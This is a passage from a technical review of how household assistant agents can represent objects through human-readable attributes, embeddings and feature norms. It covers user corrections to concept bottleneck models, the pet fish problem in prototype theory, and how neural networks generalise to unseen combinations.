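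For the sparrows, people chose well which attributes to change, correcting 33% of the wrong values and changing only 5% of the right ones, though two thirds of the errors remained. About a third of those who could change attributes never did. When people changed at least one attribute of a sparrow, they classified it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% otherwise. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help most when the task is hard and the attributes are easy to see. The results fit that conclusion, but the difference for sparrows may be partly because more careful participants made more changes.

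Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found no clear benefit from letting people correct a network's attributes. In their larger study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a network. Seeing its attributes, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with a good network and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a worse one. Being able to change the attributes brought no significant further gain, and only 29 of the 243 changes altered the recommended move. With 13 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

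In a smaller study, 12 people with dermatology expertise judged pictures of skin conditions. Those who changed attributes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. In both studies, people often made the attribute values more accurate without improving the network's advice. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the network and the participants gave weight to different attributes.

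Even accurate corrections can make right answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which a program, rather than a person, raised the value of every attribute that the dataset's labels listed as present. On bird photographs, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, but one in ten of the answers that had been right became wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%, and fewer than 3% of the right answers became wrong.

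Users may do better at correcting a record of their own preferences, which they know best. Furby and colleagues cite an experiment in which a document recommender became 20–47% more accurate after people edited attribute values. Recommending documents is closer to a household assistant's task than identifying sparrows is.

### What can a person edit in an embedding?

A person can also remove an attribute from a learned embedding if a probe has found the direction that represents it. In the first section's dense table, subtracting the direction for "can be carried in one hand" from the lamp's vector gives 1.154, 1.154 and −0.578, which is the chandelier's vector apart from rounding. Subtracting it from the book's vector as well reduces the book's similarity to the lamp from 0.29 to 0. Deleting that attribute's column from the attribute table has the same effect.

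The removal is this clean because the directions for light, print and portability are at right angles. In a real embedding, they often are not. If the directions for attributes a and b both have length one and a cosine of r, removing a also changes b:

change in score(b) = −r × score(a)

With r = 0.6, an object that scored 1 for attribute a loses 0.6 from its score for attribute b.

Choosing which direction to remove for an attribute is also hard. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two collections of photographs to find directions for the same 32 attributes in the same network, one set from each collection. Both sets of directions detected the attributes fairly well, but the two directions for an attribute had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, so removing one would leave the other almost intact.

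The features that a sparse autoencoder finds can have misleading labels. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for exploring these features in language models. One user interested in superheroes found a feature that could steer the model's text towards such characters. A second feature seemed related, but a test showed that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

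*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) argued that methods for explaining a network after training don't allow straightforward changes to its attributes. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoided this problem by leaving the embedding unchanged and editing the classifier that follows it. They measured how far a picture's embedding points in the direction of each named attribute, and trained a simple classifier on those measurements. Setting an attribute's weight to zero for one class affects every later decision about that class.

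Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers tried to correct nine classifiers, each with a deliberate flaw. For one classifier, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test pictures did not. Participants saw the ten attributes with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that made no sense, which took about 34 seconds per classifier.

| Change to the classifier | Accuracy on the affected class |
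|---|---|
| none | 62.0% |
| random deletions | 60.4% |
| people's deletions | 71.9% |
| retraining on pictures without the flaw | 82.4% |

All thirty participants improved the average accuracy of their nine classifiers. This is stronger evidence for the value of named attributes than the studies of single corrections, because deleting one attribute can correct many decisions. But the participants were specialists, the flaws were easy to recognise by name, and the results don't show whether accuracy on other classes fell.

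Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid that keeps the raw embedding alongside the attributes. The embedding may then still contain information about the cat after someone deletes the cat attribute. When the researchers removed the known flaw themselves, accuracy rose by 9.3 points without the raw embedding and by 5.8 points with it. In the user study, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points, so the leftover information doesn't always do much harm.

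Correcting a language model is easier than finding and deleting workflow patterns. Someone using GPT-5.1 as an assistant can tell it not to switch on the lamp after putting a book away. But they cannot calculate beforehand what else the instruction will change, as they can when a correction changes the scores for the lamp, the television and the microwave.

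## New objects, new contexts and new combinations

A household assistant will eventually encounter an object with no row in the table, a familiar object that someone wants for an unusual purpose, or a phrase that combines familiar words in a new way. Named attributes should help in all three cases, because most unfamiliar things combine familiar properties. But researchers have tested attributes mainly on new objects that closely resemble known ones.

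### Objects outside the table

NOVA covers 786 objects. THINGS, the photograph collection used in the odd-one-out experiments, covers 1,854, so at least 1,068 of its everyday objects have no row in NOVA. Without attributes, such an object has no compound concepts in Fu and Sridharan's program, so its concept score and pattern score are both zero. In the example where the user has just put a book on the table, the lamp's total would be 0.19 if it had no row, and the television would have the highest total, 0.36.

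The agent experiment didn't test this case. The new objects were similar to familiar ones, such as a mug for a user whose routines involve cups. They all had rows in NOVA already and were among the 66 objects from which the program built its compound concepts. They were new only in that this user had never asked for them. The agent's 44.6% on rare targets doesn't measure performance on these objects alone, because that group also includes objects the user had requested up to five times. A mug is also similar to a cup under almost any description, including a learned embedding. A harder test would remove the mug's row from NOVA, build the compound concepts from the other 65 objects, and only then work out the mug's attributes.

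Someone has to supply the missing row. At the rate the NOVA researchers paid, five human judgments on each of the 3,983 attributes would cost about $250 per object. A language model can answer the same questions for much less, detectors can estimate attributes from a photograph, and probes can estimate them from an embedding. All these methods make mistakes. Compound concepts make missed attributes more costly, because an object must have every attribute in the set. If a model recognises a true attribute with probability H and its misses are independent, the object keeps a compound concept of k attributes with probability Hᵏ:

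| Hit rate H | Two attributes | Three attributes | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 86% | 80% | 70% |
| 83% | 69% | 57% | 39% |
| 75% | 56% | 42% | 24% |

Each of these three hit rates would fit NOVA's reported accuracy under different assumptions. At the lowest rate, a new object would lose three quarters of its five-attribute concepts. The real loss is probably smaller, because many of the attribute sets contain paraphrases, which a model tends to get right or wrong together.

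A complete row can still omit important attributes of a new object, because the columns come from descriptions of older objects. If nobody wrote "cleans the floor by itself" about any of the 786 objects, a robot vacuum cleaner would get little more than the attributes of a small round appliance. Adding that column wouldn't help the agent at first, because a compound concept must apply to at least seven objects.

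The clearest advantage of embeddings over a table of attributes is that a network can produce an embedding for any word or photograph, not only for a fixed list of objects. The embedding may be poor, for example if the object is a product released after the network was trained. The same network would then probably fill in the object's attributes poorly too, but a person could read and correct them.

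### What people leave out and where their lists differ

Adding objects doesn't fill gaps in the descriptions. *Principled connections guide semantic feature production* gives the example that people readily recall that scissors cut things but tend not to recall that they have handles. It explains this by a link between a kind of object and what people consider normal for it. In two experiments, people readily accepted statements like "all normal cars have four wheels" about the attributes that participants list most often. If this is right, norms describe a normal pair of scissors and don't cover a user's blunt pair.

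In *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings*, Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues note that a dog has molecules and a liver as well as a tail, yet people mention the tail. They analysed 4,436 words and the 69,284 attributes people had listed for them, and found that more concrete words had more concrete attributes, with a correlation of 0.83. They also conclude that people lean towards attributes even more concrete than the word itself, based on a regression constant of 2.78 that they read as the value for the most abstract words. But they had centred the word ratings on their average, so the constant is the value for a word of average concreteness. The correlation still suggests that lists for household objects will contain many visible parts and few abstract attributes like "loyal". This matters for an assistant because people often choose things for abstract qualities, such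 as being healthy, cheap or comforting.

Feature verification can restore an attribute only if somebody listed it for at least one object. It can restore the scissors' handles, since somebody will have listed handles for another object and so created a column for them. Data cleaning removes more attributes, and Pattullo and colleagues suspect that it discarded valid but unusual ones from the norms they used. Those norms included an attribute only if at least 16% of participants gave it or it was among the five most frequent for that word.

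Different procedures also produce different lists. In *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, Antal and de Almeida (2026) collected attributes for a set of line drawings that psychologists have used since 1980. A hundred people saw every drawing and gave three one-word attributes for each. Antal and de Almeida then compared the attributes for 157 of the objects with those in three older sets of norms. Participants had read words for the McRae and CSLB norms and seen colour photographs for the norms by Hovhannisyan and colleagues.

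| Older norms | Correlation in number of attributes per object | Correlation in number of distinctive attributes | Correlation in similarities between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (words) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| CSLB (words) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Hovhannisyan (photographs) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

They call the correlations with the two word-based norms strong. That is fair for the last column but not for the first, where a correlation of 0.29 means that one count accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

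The weak correlations in the first column are less worrying than they look, because the counts measure different things. Antal and de Almeida's participants always gave three answers, so an object gets a high count when their answers are spread over many attributes. In the McRae norms, a high count can also mean that each person listed many attributes. The cutoff of five mentions is much easier to reach among 100 people than among 30.

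The similarities between objects matter more to a program that carries preferences from one object to another. With correlations around 0.65, and assuming roughly normal distributions, two sets of norms would differ on which of two objects is more like a third in a little over a quarter of randomly chosen cases. They probably differ more often for closely related objects, because part of the correlation comes from easy contrasts, such as between animals and clothing.

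Some of the differences come from the researchers' editing. Antal and de Almeida shortened "long-necked" to "neck", reasoning that people who wrote it wanted to draw attention to the giraffe's neck. In a table of ones and zeros, "neck" alone can't distinguish a giraffe from a horse. The CSLB researchers kept both "has a long neck" and "has a neck".

### Familiar objects, unfamiliar purposes

The attributes that matter also depend on what a person is doing. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, distinguishes properties that come to mind whenever someone thinks of an object from properties that come to mind only in a relevant situation. Thinking of a basketball may always bring "round" to mind, but it brings "floats" to mind only when water is nearby.

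Situations can also create whole categories. Barsalou's best-known example is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. The category is useful because it serves a goal, though its members share hardly any of the attributes that normally occur together. The dog has far more in common with other mammals, most of which are outside the category, than with the stereo or the blanket.

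This is a serious problem for compound concepts, because lift depends on regularities that ad hoc categories don't follow. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since the norms are unlikely to contain any group of attributes that the children, the stereo and the blanket share and everything else lacks. People nevertheless handle such categories well. Barsalou found that they regard some members as better examples than others, as they do with fruit or furniture, although the categories are much less established in memory. His explanation is that people compare each item's properties with the idea of the category on the spot. A program could do something similar with a table, provided it had a list of the attributes the goal required.

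Suppose someone wants to hang a picture and has no hammer. A shoe with a solid heel would do. Here is a small table for the choice:

| | has a hard part | can be held in one hand | breaks easily | is worn on the foot | is a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shoe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The shoe and the mug each share two attributes with the hammer, and both have a cosine of 0.67 with it. By this measure the mug is as good a substitute as the shoe. To prefer the shoe, the program needs weights that depend on the goal g:

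fit(x, g) = Σ w_m(g) × A_xm

A_xm is the table's entry for object x and attribute m. For hitting a nail, "has a hard part" and "can be held in one hand" might each have a weight of 1, "breaks easily" a weight of −1, and the rest zero. The hammer and the shoe then score 2, and the mug and the sock score 1.

But this works only if the table records that a shoe has a hard part. People describing shoes are more likely to mention laces, soles and feet, and without that entry the shoe scores no higher than the sock. Someone could add a column "can be used as a hammer" and check it for every object. That column would also apply to a saucepan, a stone and a heavy book, and each improvised use would need another column. As Barsalou notes, the number of ad hoc categories is indefinitely large.

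Fu and Sridharan's program learns which compound concepts go with each of its 12 actions, but it has no weights for goals that a user hasn't had before. A language model could supply those weights, because text contains a lot about what people use when they have no hammer. The model could also name a substitute directly, but if it lists the weights first, a person can see if it has left out fragility, for example, and correct that.

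A fixed table also leaves out temporary states. In another of Fu and Sridharan's examples, the agent has just filled a cup from a kettle when the user says, "Please give me the hot beverage." The totals are 0.43 for the cup, 0.27 for a thermos and 0.30 for the kettle, so the agent correctly hands over the cup. But it chooses the cup because it handled that object last, and nothing in the calculation refers to heat. If the agent had put the kettle back on the counter after filling the cup, the published formula would give the kettle 0.38 and the cup 0.36, and the agent would have to ask the user.

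### Collecting norms in context

Researchers could instead ask people to describe objects in particular situations. Frassinelli and Lenci (2012), in *Concepts in context*, did this with eight objects: an apple, a banana, a bear, a horse, a bike, a car, a hammer and a knife. They chose two common situations for each, such as an apple ripening on a tree and an apple for sale at a market, and presented them as a picture or a sentence. In another condition, people saw only the object's name. Each of the 125 participants described all eight objects, in different conditions, and together they produced 6,922 attributes.

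The situation made no significant difference to how many attributes people listed. To see whether it affected which ones, Frassinelli and Lenci counted the attributes that people gave in only one of an object's two situations:

| Kind of attribute | Example | Share given in only one situation |
|---|---|---|
| broader category | a car is a vehicle | 8% |
| function | a car is used for transportation | 25% |
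| location | a banana grows in tropical climates | 44% |
| association | a car is associated with speed | 58% |
| conditional fact | an apple is good with cinnamon | 62% |

The share was 20% overall for attributes of the object itself, such as its parts and materials. Frassinelli and Lenci conclude that objects have a large core of stable attributes and a smaller group that changes with the situation.

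The figures probably exaggerate the effect of the situation. In the changeable group, 85% of the attributes were each mentioned by only one person, and a rare attribute can easily turn up in one situation and not the other by chance. Suppose each condition has about 25 people and the situation has no influence. If an attribute that one person in fifty thinks of appears at all, it will appear in only one of the two conditions 75% of the time, compared with under 1% for an attribute that one person in five thinks of. A better comparison would have used two groups who saw the same situation. The order of the table still seems plausible, and if it is right, a fixed table of attributes is safest for materials and parts.

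Pictures can lead people to describe the particular situation shown rather than the object in general. One of Hovhannisyan and colleagues' photographs showed a basket overflowing with toys, and people described it as "full of toys", which is not true of most baskets. Antal and de Almeida chose plain line drawings partly to avoid this, then tested whether the attributes they had collected also fit more realistic pictures. Students saw an object next to a word for a fifth of a second and judged whether the two were related. They accepted the most frequent attributes in 89% to 92% of cases, whether the object appeared as a line drawing, a coloured drawing, a photograph or part of a scene. This is good evidence that common attributes still apply when the setting changes. However, the scenes were ordinary, and no one has yet collected norms for objects in settings that suggest an unusual use,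 such as a shoe in a room with a loose nail.

### The pet fish problem

A compound concept represents attributes that already occur together in known objects. Understanding a new phrase is different because the listener may never have encountered anything it describes. Fu and Sridharan's vague commands replace a name with one word, such as "fruit" or "it", so their main experiment doesn't test phrases. In the hot beverage example, the program translated the phrase into the goal of giving the user some drinkware and omitted the word "hot".

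Psychologists and philosophers have argued about phrases since 1981, when Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised what became known as the pet fish problem. It is directed at prototype theory, which holds that a concept such as "fish" is a summary of the attributes typical of fish, and that things belong to it to a greater or lesser degree. If so, some rule should produce the degree for "pet fish" from the degrees for "pet" and "fish". The standard rule at the time came from fuzzy logic, a form of logic with degrees of truth:

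c_pet fish(x) = min(c_pet(x), c_fish(x))

A guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose it scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish. The rule gives 0.3 for "pet fish", but people would say something like 0.9. Averaging or multiplying the two scores doesn't help, because the answer has to be higher than both.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later went further and argued that concepts can't be prototypes. People can understand an unlimited number of new phrases, which seems possible only if the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its words. But what a typical pet fish is like doesn't follow from what typical pets and typical fish are like.

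In experiments published in 1987, James Hampton asked people to judge the attributes of pairs of categories, such as pets and birds, and of their combinations, such as pet birds. Most attributes of a combination came from one of its two categories, and attributes that were more important to the categories tended to be more important to the combination. Combinations kept attributes that were necessary for either category and lost those that were impossible for either. A pet fish, for example, has gills but not the fur typical of pets. Some attributes of a combination, which psychologists call emergent attributes, belonged to neither category. People said that pet birds live in cages and can talk, although they didn't say this of pets or of birds in general.

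Hampton also found that people don't treat a combination of concepts as the overlap of two sets. Many who deny that chess is a sport accept it as a sport that is also a game. Fu and Sridharan's program applies a compound concept only to objects that have every attribute in it, so it can't classify chess as a sport that is also a game unless it also classifies chess as a sport.

### How prototype theorists reply

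Smith, Osherson and colleagues proposed a better rule for phrases with an adjective. They describe an object by dimensions such as colour and shape, and distribute votes among the possible values of each. An adjective moves all the votes on its dimension to one value and gives that dimension more weight. They then calculate similarity with Tversky's contrast model, in which shared votes increase similarity and unshared votes reduce it.

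Suppose "apple" has 20 votes for red, 10 for green and 15 for round, and one particular apple has 30 for red and 15 for round. They share 35 votes, and each has 10 that the other lacks, so the similarity is 35 − 10 − 10 = 15. In "red apple", all 30 colour votes go to red. The particular apple shares all 45 votes with "red apple", so the similarity is 45 even before colour gets more weight. This apple is therefore a better example of a red apple than of an apple, which the minimum rule doesn't allow.

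This rule is too simple for many ordinary phrases, because an adjective can change more than the dimension it names. People consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. A table with a single row for "spoon" cannot record that wooden spoons tend to be large. The meaning of an adjective can also depend on the noun. People judge grey to be more similar to white than to black for hair, but more similar to black for clouds.

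Hampton explained emergent attributes by saying that people use more than the two prototypes. They also remember pet birds they have seen and reason about what keeping a bird indoors would involve. This explains why people associate pet birds with cages, but it also means Fodor and Lepore were partly right, because the typical pet bird then can't be calculated from "pet" and "bird" alone. Defenders of prototypes can respond that what a phrase applies to is a separate question from what people expect of those things. Which animals count as pet fish may follow from the two words, since a pet fish is a fish that someone keeps as a pet, while people's expectations about pet fish draw on everything they know. This seems the most reasonable view, although it gives prototypes a smaller role than their early supporters had in mind.

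If a user asks an assistant for "the travel mug", it must find something that is a mug and suitable for travel, and it helps to expect a lid. An attribute table can include the lid if it has a row for travel mugs. Otherwise, that information has to come from general knowledge. Language models have an advantage here because they learn from text in which people mention travel mugs and pet birds. But a correct answer about a familiar phrase doesn't show that a model combined the meanings of its words, because it may have learned the phrase as a whole.

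### Attributes and learning from a few examples

Attributes can help a network learn new categories even if no later decision passes through them. Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert (2019) trained an image network on categories with attribute labels and added a penalty that encouraged each picture's vector f(x) to agree with the sum of vectors for its attributes:

f(x) ≈ Σ v_a, summed over the attributes a of x

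The network then had to learn new categories from a few pictures each, without attribute labels. On collections of birds, scenes and everyday photographs, it needed fewer examples than a network trained without the penalty. This method requires attributes only during the first stage of training, unlike the method of recognising unseen animals from a description.

Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2021) had a network compare examples one human-interpretable part at a time, such as a bird's beak or its wings, and then combine the results. On the hardest tasks, which provided only one example of each category, its accuracy was 6% to 15% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods.

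Both results support the idea that human descriptions help when data is scarce. They are weaker evidence about current systems, because the networks were small and trained on modest collections of pictures. A network such as CLIP has learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and captions name many attributes, so adding attribute labels may help it less. A more relevant test for household objects would teach a large pretrained network new objects from one or two examples, once with attribute labels and once without.

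### When networks handle unseen combinations

In their review of the literature, Fu and Sridharan report that neural networks can generalise to new combinations when the data has a structure they can learn, the network can match that structure, and training covers enough of the relevant combinations. Otherwise, networks may rely on combinations they have seen or on statistical shortcuts. This qualifies an old argument for building attributes into a system, which is that neural networks memorise the combinations in their training data and fail on others.

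One of the works they cite, by Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), shows mathematically why separate attributes are not enough. They analysed models whose internal description of the input already consists of clean, separate parts and stays fixed during training. Such a model can only add up a value for each part, and for each set of parts, that occurred in training:

f(x) = Σ v_S, summed over the sets S of parts of x that occurred in training

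An unseen combination adds no value of its own to the prediction, so the prediction depends entirely on the combination's smaller pieces. Image networks trained on similar tasks behaved much as the theory predicts.

The same restriction applies to Fu and Sridharan's concept score, which also adds up values for sets of attributes. If a user has asked for hot coffee ten times and cold juice ten times, a simplified version that also counts single attributes gives hot coffee 0.5 for "hot", 0.5 for "coffee" and 0.5 for the pair, a total of 1.5. Iced coffee gets 0.5 for "cold" and 0.5 for "coffee", a total of 1.0, and hot juice also gets 1.0. The program therefore rates iced coffee and hot juice as equally likely, although most people would guess that iced coffee is the better offer. Readable attributes alone don't enable a system to judge new combinations.

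Redhardt, Akram and Schug trained standard networks on families of tasks made up of shared components, then tested them on unseen combinations. Making the network and the training set larger was enough to produce good generalisation, provided that training covered the range of tasks sufficiently. They also proved that the number of neurons a network needs can grow in proportion to the number of components, even though the number of combinations grows much faster (ten yes-or-no properties, for example, have 1,024 combinations).

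This counts against the view that networks need built-in attributes to combine things. But the condition about coverage matters, because 150 interactions with one user don't come close to covering the possible combinations of objects and situations. A large network has to learn to combine things in earlier training.

Language models show a related weakness. Press and colleagues (2023) found that models often answered two simple questions correctly but failed a question that required combining the answers, a difference they call the compositionality gap. Fu and Sridharan write that the gap doesn't necessarily close with more data, but the experiment tested model size instead, and the gap didn't shrink as GPT-3 models grew larger. It did shrink when a model first wrote out and answered the intermediate questions. GPT-5.1 already reasoned step by step in Fu and Sridharan's comparison, so the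 gap may not explain its low score.

Redhardt and colleagues also found that when a network handled new combinations well, a weighted sum of its internal values was enough to recover the components of the task. They report that how well this recovery works is also related to image generators' failures to combine familiar concepts.
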